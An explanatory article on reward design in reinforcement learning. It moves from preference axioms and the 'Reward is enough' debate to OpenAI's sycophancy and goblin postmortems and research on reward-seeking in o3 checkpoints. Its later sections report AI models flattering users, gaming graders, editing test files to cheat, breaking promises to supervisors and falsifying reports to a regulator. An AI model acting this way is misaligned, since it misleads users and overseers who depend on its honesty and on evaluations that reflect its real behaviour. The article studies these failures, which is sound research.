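A limit on an average can violate the independence condition. Suppose the warehouse robot's designer wants as many parcels as possible, provided that the robot averages no more than half a collision per run. The designer prefers the careful run (7 parcels, no collision) to the reckless one (12 parcels, 1 collision), because the reckless run breaks the limit. But if each is mixed half and half with more careful runs, the preference reverses. The careful mixture still averages 7 parcels, while the reckless mixture averages 9.5 parcels and half a collision, which is within the limit. No single reward can represent both preferences.

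Continuity fails for a designer who won't accept any risk of a collision. Given a choice between 7 parcels for certain and a gamble between 8 parcels and a crash, this designer prefers the gamble if the chance of a crash is zero, but prefers the 7 parcels if it is even one in a billion. No crash probability makes the two options equally good, whereas under a weighted sum one always does.

The first four conditions are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. They guarantee that some number can represent the worth of a whole history. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the change in that number, but calculating the change might require the entire past.

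The fifth condition removes the need to consider the past. Its factor, γ, is the discount, which can vary from step to step but can't be negative. In the two-room task, green in the second room is better after red in the first, and red is better after green. The first button would therefore have to reverse the sign of the difference between the two futures, which a non-negative factor can't do. Recording the last colour in the state solves this because "green after red" and "green after green" become separate events, each with its own reward.

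These conditions apply to what a designer wants, so evidence that people often choose inconsistently doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis. Someone may break a diet every evening and still consistently prefer to keep it. It is also possible to reject one of the conditions. For example, someone who gives safety strict priority can argue that continuity describes good values poorly, and the theorem doesn't settle whether they are right.

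### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. Their best argument is that a simple reward can require complicated abilities if the world is complicated enough. Suppose a machine earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it may have to recognize and handle pebbles, understand how tides move them, and persuade people to help. The designer doesn't need a separate reward for perception or language, because both help the machine collect more pebbles.

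They also regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and preferred to solve the general problem of maximizing one cumulative reward. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply by Peter Vamplew and eleven colleagues, argues that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list with one entry. A machine that can handle lists can therefore handle single rewards, but the reverse doesn't hold.

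A machine with a list of scores still needs a rule for trading one against another before it can choose an action, so part of the disagreement is about when to combine them. Vamplew and colleagues' strongest practical argument is for combining them late. If the warehouse designer raises the collision penalty from 50 points to 100, a robot that has learned to predict parcels, minutes and collisions separately can immediately recalculate the totals as −10 for the reckless run and 40 for the careful one. A robot that learned only the totals still has 40 for both and must gather new experience. Separate predictions also make it easier for people to find out which trade-off led to a bad decision.

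The reply also raises a safety concern, comparing the pebble collector to the thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up everything else to make as many paperclips as possible. More objectives could help by including things the machine should leave alone, but only if someone thinks to include them. A list of objectives that omits something important has the same weakness as a sum that omits it.

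The two sides agree more about the abilities than their titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation, and that a machine with one reward might develop its own internal objectives. Evolution is a precedent, since selection for reproduction produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. But they argue that building in separate objectives is more practical than waiting for a machine to discover them.

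The impossibility proofs don't directly refute "Reward is enough" either. Some reward could produce intelligence even though no Markov reward expresses the two-button task. Singh and Precup co-wrote both "Reward is enough" and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which appeared the same year. The proofs do count against the narrower statement that weighted combinations let a single reward represent several objectives, if "represent" is meant to cover strict priorities and limits.

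Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, side with the critics but concede that having several drives does not by itself rule out a single reward. Food may matter more when an animal is hungry, but a single reward can reflect this if hunger is part of the state. This weakens one of the biological arguments in the 2021 reply, that changing priorities are evidence against a single objective.

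Hamidi and Deacon instead object to two of the five conditions. They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, with no fact about which is better. This may be true of evolution, but an engineer training one robot usually has to rank its possible behaviours. They argue that independence fails because bodily needs act as limits, as when an animal must gather food while keeping risk below a certain level. The best policy may then be random, such as foraging half of the time, whereas a single reward always has a deterministic policy among its best. That argument is sound for limits on average risk but less convincing for death, because an animal starves in one particular winter, and a reward that stops at death takes this into account.

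Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards as a language for describing preferences. A reward of 7 has meaning only through how all the rewards together rank policies. They list strict priorities, limits and average reward over an unlimited time among the languages that can express more than a Markov reward. The Markov reward is still attractive because software can calculate returns from it efficiently, working backwards one step at a time. In their account, strict priorities lose that advantage, but several other extensions keep it. On this view, designers should consider how efficiently software can calculate with a goal language as well as what the language can express.

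### No such reward, or none that anyone has written

People who say that a goal "can't be reduced to a number" may mean that no suitable reward exists or that nobody knows how to write the reward down, and these problems have different remedies. In the two-room task, no reward that depends only on the latest step will work, so better coefficients and more human feedback won't help. The designer has to add memory or change what the training maximizes.

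For many everyday goals, no one has proved that a suitable reward doesn't exist. A reward for finishing the boat race would have been easy to write, whereas OpenAI had to estimate helpfulness from people's comparisons. *Scalar reward is not enough* illustrates the difficulty of specifying a reward with the example of a squirrel. Even if everything the squirrel does maximizes a reward called "survival", an engineer can't work out from that description how to calculate the reward for burying a nut.

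Abel and colleagues' algorithm shows that a suitable reward can exist but be hard to find. They tested it on a small grid with a goal, a fire and slippery floors, where 35% of moves went sideways. They accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire never moved in a direction that risked falling in, and relied on slipping to make progress. The usual reward, 1 point for the goal and −1 for the fire, favoured slightly different behaviour even after long training. The algorithm constructed another reward, with which an agent quickly learned one of the accepted policies. But the algorithm needed a complete description of the grid and a list of the policies the designer would accept, and someone training a robot for a real warehouse wouldn't have either of these.

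## Two ChatGPT faults traced to reward signals

The companies that train chatbots don't have a list of acceptable policies either. They combine several rewards, train the model and then test how it behaves. OpenAI has published explanations of two unintended ChatGPT habits and traced both at least partly to rewards. The chatbot began to flatter its users in April 2025, and a year later OpenAI explained why its models kept mentioning goblins.

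### The flattering update

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had released five major updates in a year to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. For each update, staff often test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI says the choice of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the model's behaviour.

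The update of 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. ChatGPT praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Other changes involved the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and the use of fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

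A reward signal can lose influence even if its weight stays the same. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The weight on the primary signal is fixed at 1.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
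|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

The flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than the candid one on the primary reward and 0.6 higher on approval, so the two answers tie at an approval weight of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. If the baseline is the average of their totals, the candid answer has an advantage of +0.03 at a weight of 0.4 and −0.03 at a weight of 0.6. At the higher weight, training makes the candid answer less likely, even though the answers and their component scores haven't changed.

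The example also shows how changes that are harmless alone can cause a problem together. Suppose an update contains two changes, each adding a signal with the same approval scores and a weight of 0.3. The candid answer still wins by 0.89 to 0.77 with either change alone but loses by 0.98 to 1.04 with both, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

The tipping point varies by question. If a user plans to stop taking an essential medicine, the candid answer might score 0.9 and 0.3 and the flattering one 0.1 and 0.9. The flattering answer would win only at an approval weight above 1.33. At a weight of 0.6, training would reward flattery about the business plan and candour about the medicine, so a test made up of medical emergencies could miss the flattery.

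### Why the tests missed it

Before OpenAI released the update, it generally did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

That result was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn approval should do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers have not become more useful.

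Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the numbers were favourable, a decision it later described as the wrong call. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the software places before a conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The new system prompt changed only the network's input, while restoring the old version brought back the old connection weights. This reversed the whole update, so staff didn't need to know which change had caused the problem.

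OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good, and to give hands-on testing more importance. These measures should help catch a similar fault, but they don't show whether OpenAI kept the thumbs signal or changed its coefficient. A shorter April post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, without explaining how to measure it.

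The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that earlier post "relatively thin". He was delighted with the longer account and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. His praise is fair for the history of the tests and the decision to release, but the explanation of the training is less complete. OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have" contributed, and it reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. It is also unclear exactly what was new about the thumbs data, since the April post describes such feedback as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models.

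### A reward for one personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

OpenAI first measured the habit after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming until a larger increase followed with GPT-5.4.

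Many of the creature mentions appeared in responses to users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt told the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt's instruction to use playful language could account for some of this by itself. To see whether training had strengthened the habit, OpenAI compared answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

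This figure shows how widespread the preference was, not how large. Even a small preference can matter, depending on the training method, which OpenAI didn't name. Under GRPO, for example, if one answer in a group mentions a goblin and the others all get the same score, a lead of 0.04 points gives the goblin answer the same advantage as a lead of 0.4.

The audit also doesn't prove that the reward responded to the word itself. Playful answers may have scored higher because they were playful, and they may also have mentioned goblins more often. Scoring the same answer twice, once with "goblin" and once with a neutral word, would show whether the word itself affected the score. Either way, the update would have made the word more likely, because it reinforces every token in a high-scoring answer.

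### Why the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But it found that as creature mentions increased in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one to the other.

A single logistic unit like the warehouse robot's shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is the probability that an answer contains a goblin. It has one input that is 1 for every answer and another that is 1 only when the Nerdy prompt is present. In this invented example, the connection weights start at −7 for the shared input and 4 for the Nerdy input.

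| Connection weights | Shared | Nerdy | Goblins with the prompt | Goblins without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −7 | 4 | 4.7% | 0.09% |
| Both rise by 0.5 | −6.5 | 4.5 | 11.9% | 0.15% |
| Only the shared one rises, by 1 | −6 | 4 | 11.9% | 0.25% |

Under Williams's rule, a connection's update is proportional to its input. With the Nerdy prompt present, both inputs are 1, so rewarding a goblin mention raises both weights equally, as in the second row. Without the prompt, the Nerdy input is 0 and its connection has no effect, but the increase in the shared weight remains. Goblin mentions therefore become about 65% more common without the prompt, even though they were never rewarded there. The shared weight stays raised unless another reward discourages creature talk in that condition.

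The near-equal increases OpenAI observed look more like the last row, where the rate rises about 2.5 times with the prompt and 2.7 times without it. That would fit a network in which most of the change was in connections that affect both kinds of answer. A language model uses the same connection weights for every prompt, and much of what it needs to write a metaphor is presumably the same whichever personality a user has chosen.

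In the GPT-4o example, lowering the approval weight from 0.6 to 0.4 is enough to make the candid answer score highest again. Lowering the coefficient on the Nerdy reward would make the goblin habit grow more slowly, but it wouldn't confine the habit to the Nerdy personality, because each update would still be divided between the shared and Nerdy connections in the same way. The designer chooses when a reward applies, but the gradient determines which connection weights it changes, and those weights may affect every other conversation.

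OpenAI also described how the habit could spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised learning. If rewarded answers mention goblins more often, the examples may too, and training on them makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. Suppose a model would mention goblins in 3 out of 1,000 answers, but 30 out of 1,000 reused answers mention them. Supervised learning will push the model's rate towards 30 in 1,000, even if the original reward no longer exists.

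OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 dropped. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised training data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

By then OpenAI had removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For Codex, its coding tool, the company added an instruction that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The instruction did not change the model's connection weights. According to Mother Jones, *Wired* reported the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. OpenAI's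 post included a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the creature references back.

### Teaching the habit on purpose

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a habit spreads in models with 4 and 8 billion connection weights. They used supervised learning to train the models on answers that all mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt before every example, and then tested them with other prompts.

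After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the smaller model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers with that prompt and 39.4% of its answers with others. After training with a version of the Nerdy prompt's opening line, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where goblins appeared about 62 percentage points more often than elsewhere. Shared connection weights allow a habit to spread from one prompt to others but don't guarantee that it will.

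Zhao and colleagues propose that habits spread further when the training prompt puts the network close to its default state. They measured this closeness by comparing the network's average internal activity under each prompt with its activity without an added prompt. Across 120 trained models, habits learned under more distant prompts tended to spread less, with average correlations of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger.

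They also looked for where in the network the habit took effect. While a trained model processed a question, they replaced some of its internal activity with the untrained model's. This worked best on the words of the system prompt for habits that had stayed in place, and on the marker that opens every answer for habits that had spread. That marker is the same whatever the prompt.

The habit spread to other prompts much more when the model had already learned it. After training only under three prompts that each described a character, goblins appeared in 0.4% of answers under other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the habit with no system prompt and then trained under the same three, goblins appeared in 68.0% of those answers. The first stage alone had produced 46.4%, so the later training added about 22 percentage points under prompts it had not used.

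If OpenAI removed the Nerdy prompt from reused answers before training on them, those answers would have had much the same effect as the prompt-free examples, and reuse could explain a large part of the spread. OpenAI hasn't said whether it removed the prompt.

A rewarded habit can also spread without reuse. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO and a single system prompt to train the smaller model on programming problems whose automatic check could be fooled. Wrong solutions that fooled the check rose from none to 49.8% of answers with that prompt, and to between 41.8% and 54.7% with three others, including one with an instruction not to cheat. The result shows that reward alone can cause this kind of spread, but not that reward alone caused the goblins, because the experiment involved a different habit and a much smaller model than ChatGPT's.

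The same researchers limited the spread by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers when there was no system prompt. InstructGPT's drift penalty applied to the answers that training was rewarding, whereas this one applies to a condition where the designer wants no change. In the supervised goblin test, the new penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. In the programming test, it reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under all four prompts and kept most of the improvement in accuracy.

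### What OpenAI hasn't published

Critics of the goblin explanation mostly accept that the habit transferred but object to the missing measurements. Bogdanovici notes in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI gave no absolute rates or confidence intervals. A 175% increase could mean going from 1 answer in 100,000 to nearly 3, or from 1 in 100 to nearly 3. OpenAI also didn't say how much the Nerdy prompt, the reward and the reused answers each contributed, or whether the reward came from people, a reward model or some other grader. It reported no test of how well its repairs worked.

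Bogdanovici also points out that the investigation began with complaints about overfamiliarity, and that OpenAI never reported what came of them. The Nerdy reward could also have encouraged compliments or a mentor's tone, and these might have spread in the same way. *the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed this habit only because it involved a single searchable word. Changes in formatting or in how confident a model sounds would be much harder to spot. The essay concludes that unnoticed leaks are probably far more common than noticed ones. That is plausible, but nobody has counted them, and one case that was noticed because it was conspicuous can't show how common they are.

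OpenAI also hasn't published the coefficients on GPT-4o's primary reward and thumbs signal, so outsiders can't calculate how close the earlier mixture was to a tipping point. Both explanations rest on the company's analysis of its own data, without an outside check. To measure how much the thumbs signal contributed, a researcher would have to repeat the April 2025 training without that signal, keeping everything else unchanged. The equivalent test for the goblins would need two training runs, one with the Nerdy reward but no reused answers, and another with the reused answers but no Nerdy reward.

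## OpenAI's o3 checkpoints: what a network learns from its grader

The reward that encouraged ChatGPT's goblins could affect later answers only by changing connection weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights kept the same value, to within 0.00001. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised learning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

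In two experiments, researchers noted which weights training had changed, then retrained the starting model with all the other weights frozen. The result was almost identical to the model from the first training run. In one of the experiments, the retrained model answered slightly more mathematics problems correctly, 72.2% against 69.8%.

### Changes too small to see

Mukherjee and colleagues thought the main reason was that the models had trained on answers close to those they already tended to give. Later studies suggest that rounding also contributes. Training software usually applies updates to a precise copy of each weight and generates answers with a copy rounded to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. At a common learning rate, the Adam optimizer moves a weight by roughly 0.000001 per step, so a weight near 0.02 may have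 to move in the same direction for about 60 steps before its rounded copy changes.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next. The reward was affecting almost the whole network, but most of the changes were too small to show up in the rounded copy.

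The weight changes that rounding hides can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. When the model answered using its precise weights, one training step raised its accuracy on 64 puzzles from 17% to 84%. With rounded weights, accuracy was still 19% after three steps. They propose rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, and calculating each update from the same rounded weights that produced the answers. In 25 matched comparisons across several models and tasks, this method did better than ordinary rounding 18 times and worse once.

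The starting model, as well as rounding, influences where visible weight changes appear, whatever the reward is for. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test suited to bfloat16 and found that between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, as the rounding explanation predicts. But they also compared five training runs that began from the same model and used different data and methods. In the layer they examined, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

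### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail reward also contains little information. If an attempt passes with probability p, its result provides on average

information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result provides 1 bit of information on average when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes 90% of the time and 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. If the model always fails, the result provides no information, and GRPO's advantages are all zero because every attempt gets the same score. In pretraining, by contrast, where a model learns to predict ordinary text, every token comes with a correct answer. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses why reinforcement learning works at all when a single number, often just success or failure, may be the only feedback on an attempt of several hundred thousand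 tokens.

In Gao and Gao's experiments, the model made 192 attempts per training step and, with random rounding, solved about 97% of new logic puzzles by step 40. If the grader marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, the model had received at most 7,680 bits by then, slightly less than a kilobyte. Its rounded weights take up 3.4 gigabytes. A kilobyte is too little to teach a network logic from nothing, but it can be enough to select the more successful of the methods the network already has, since ten bits can single out one option from 1,024.

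This also helps explain why training very few weights can be enough. A technique called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues, remarks that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to represent updates from a megabit or gigabit of data. As Zhu and colleagues note, the paper found that even the smallest version of LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning. That version trains about 3 million weights for a model with 8 billion.

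The one-bit reward records whether the grader accepted the answer, but not why the model gave it. A model trying to solve the problem and a model trying to satisfy the grader may write the same program. They would then get the same reward, so the update could not favour one over the other.

### A habit or a target

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that people were too quick to assume that trained systems would aim at reward. He describes a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a bin. The resulting update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and picking it up, and none of these has to involve the button. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses getting the reward over finishing the task when it can do only one. He did not expect training to produce such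 a system by default.

Turner responds to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't try to have as many descendants as possible.

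In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that this changes once a system understands the world well, because choosing the action expected to earn the most reward will then tend to score higher than trying to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden added that small differences are enough if they are always present. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of answers when a model tries to do the task and 93% when it works out what the grader checks. If training samples both approaches equally often, the average reward is 0.915, so trying to do the task has an average advantage of −0.015 and working out what the grader checks has one of +0.015. Over thousands of updates, this difference could decide which approach the model ends up using. With a perfect grader, neither approach would have an advantage.

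The grader can become a target, though, only if the network can represent it. The warehouse robot's single unit can't, because its only inputs are a backlog reading and a crowding reading. A language model has already learned from books and websites what unit tests, examiners and reinforcement learning are. Suppose that while reasoning about a problem, it writes that the hidden tests probably check only the output format. This remark becomes part of the input for later tokens, although the network never receives the reward itself as an input. If the answer then scores well, training applies the advantage to every token, including those in the remark, so similar remarks become more likely.

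Turner explicitly excluded language models from the essay's analysis. Turner has since accepted that training could strengthen reward-related thoughts in them, while still predicting that they won't mainly pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says reward-seeking is plausible but argues that some related motives are at least as plausible and bring different risks.

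### Two copies, opposite documents

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, worked with OpenAI on a way to test for this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here is a claim that the network absorbed in training and that affects what it does. The definition is broader than Turner's because the model may want approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else. It excludes the boat that circled for points, because the boat had no representation of a grader.

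*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes how a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a copy of the model saved partway through training, responded when a user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

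Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement. A capable model may recognize that a grader described in the prompt is a trick and choose whatever it thinks the real evaluators want. It may also act on a belief without writing about it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but acted in ways aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%.

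Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. They started with harmless choices of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. About 4,600 documents described a world in which OpenAI's automated grader gives higher scores for comprehensions. None showed an AI system favouring comprehensions for this reason, because the model might have copied that behaviour.

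If the model writes more comprehensions after this training, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions, since the grader presumably rewards them for a reason. In an early experiment, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. After training on documents about an invented European law that required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and wrote comprehensions.

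The solution was to describe a second authority with the opposite preference. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the other authority prefers them

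Three imaginary models show how it works.

| Model's tendency | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Nearly always writes comprehensions | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Subtracting cancels out the third model's fixed habit. But a gap of zero is ambiguous, because a model that weights the grader and the users equally would also score zero.

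To average over different tasks, Højmark and colleagues converted each rate to log-odds: they divided the rate by one minus the rate and took the natural logarithm. This scale gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% both count as about 1.

### The gap during o3's training

The main test used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run meant to make o3 more capable. The run did not include safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. European law served as a control because it should matter little when a model writes code.

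On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed little by comparison. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but the results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

Højmark and colleagues take the flat pairs as evidence that the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a general increase in responsiveness could also leave a pair flat. For example, an early checkpoint might have a gap of 0.5 in favour of the grader and no gap between users and leadership. If a later checkpoint responds twice as strongly to all the documents, the first gap doubles to 1 and the second stays at zero. A separate check matters more to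 their case than the flat pairs do. The researchers examined whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or recalled more because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the rise.

### A broken promise

Comprehensions and loops are equally good, so a model does no harm by following the grader's preference between them. The researchers next described a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped.

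The test prompted the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a programming task that required the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise. Each rate is based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
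|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it was trained on any of these documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The leadership's demand for honesty barely reduced this rate, but the same demand from the grader brought it close to zero. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, and it went on to make the promise and break it by using the tool.

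The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator. Both tests resemble the situations in the documents, so they don't show how far the effect extends. The results are still a problem for anyone testing honesty, because the version that broke its promise only 9% of the time would look fairly trustworthy even though its behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader.

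### Models with a known target

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, one each to satisfy users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which of these each version had been trained to satisfy. For example, when choosing between comprehensions and loops, the version trained to satisfy the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On three broader sets of tasks, however, the version trained to satisfy users slightly favoured the grader.

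The researchers blame that version's training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. They may be right, since that version's gaps did move towards users compared with the original model's. But a gap of +20 could reflect the model, or documents that make one authority more convincing than another. Comparing two checkpoints on the same documents is therefore more reliable than looking at the size of a single gap.

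Redwood Research supplied a more independent test. It had used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On short Python problems, the original gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader's choice between comprehensions and loops by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated favoured it by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already judged that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more than Kimi K2.5.

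The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, yet the models became more responsive to a grader's stylistic preferences. This is good evidence that the cheating model had learned something broader than one trick. A model could learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without representing a grader, and there would be no reason for that habit to affect how it builds a list.

### When cheating spreads

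Reward hacking may also affect behaviour unrelated to programming. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, as evidence that models which learn to cheat in coding tasks behave worse on prompts unlike those in their training. They interpret this to mean that such models learn to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

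A method called inoculation prompting reduced the spread. During training, the prompt tells the model that the exploit is acceptable. The model still gets a reward for using it, but doing so no longer goes against its instructions, so the update has less disobedience to reinforce. The answer and the reward can be exactly the same with or without this prompt, but the network produces the answer in a different situation, so the update strengthens different connections.

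Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy. They cite a 2026 study by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common fixes of this kind can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it.

Punishing bad behaviour could have a similar weakness in a reward-seeking model. If a developer gives the late o3 checkpoint a low reward for each broken promise, training may make it value promises more, or may only teach it that this grader checks them. Either change would improve its score on the promise test, but only the first would help when the model had reason to think nobody was checking.

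### Artificial beliefs and one training run

The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. OpenAI has not released the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can apply the method to open models but can't repeat its main result. It is also unclear how far the rise applies to finished products, which do receive safety training. A reader of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that good safety training might strengthen other preferences enough to compete with the grader's. The same reader pointed out that gpt-oss-120b still leaned towards the grader after safety training.

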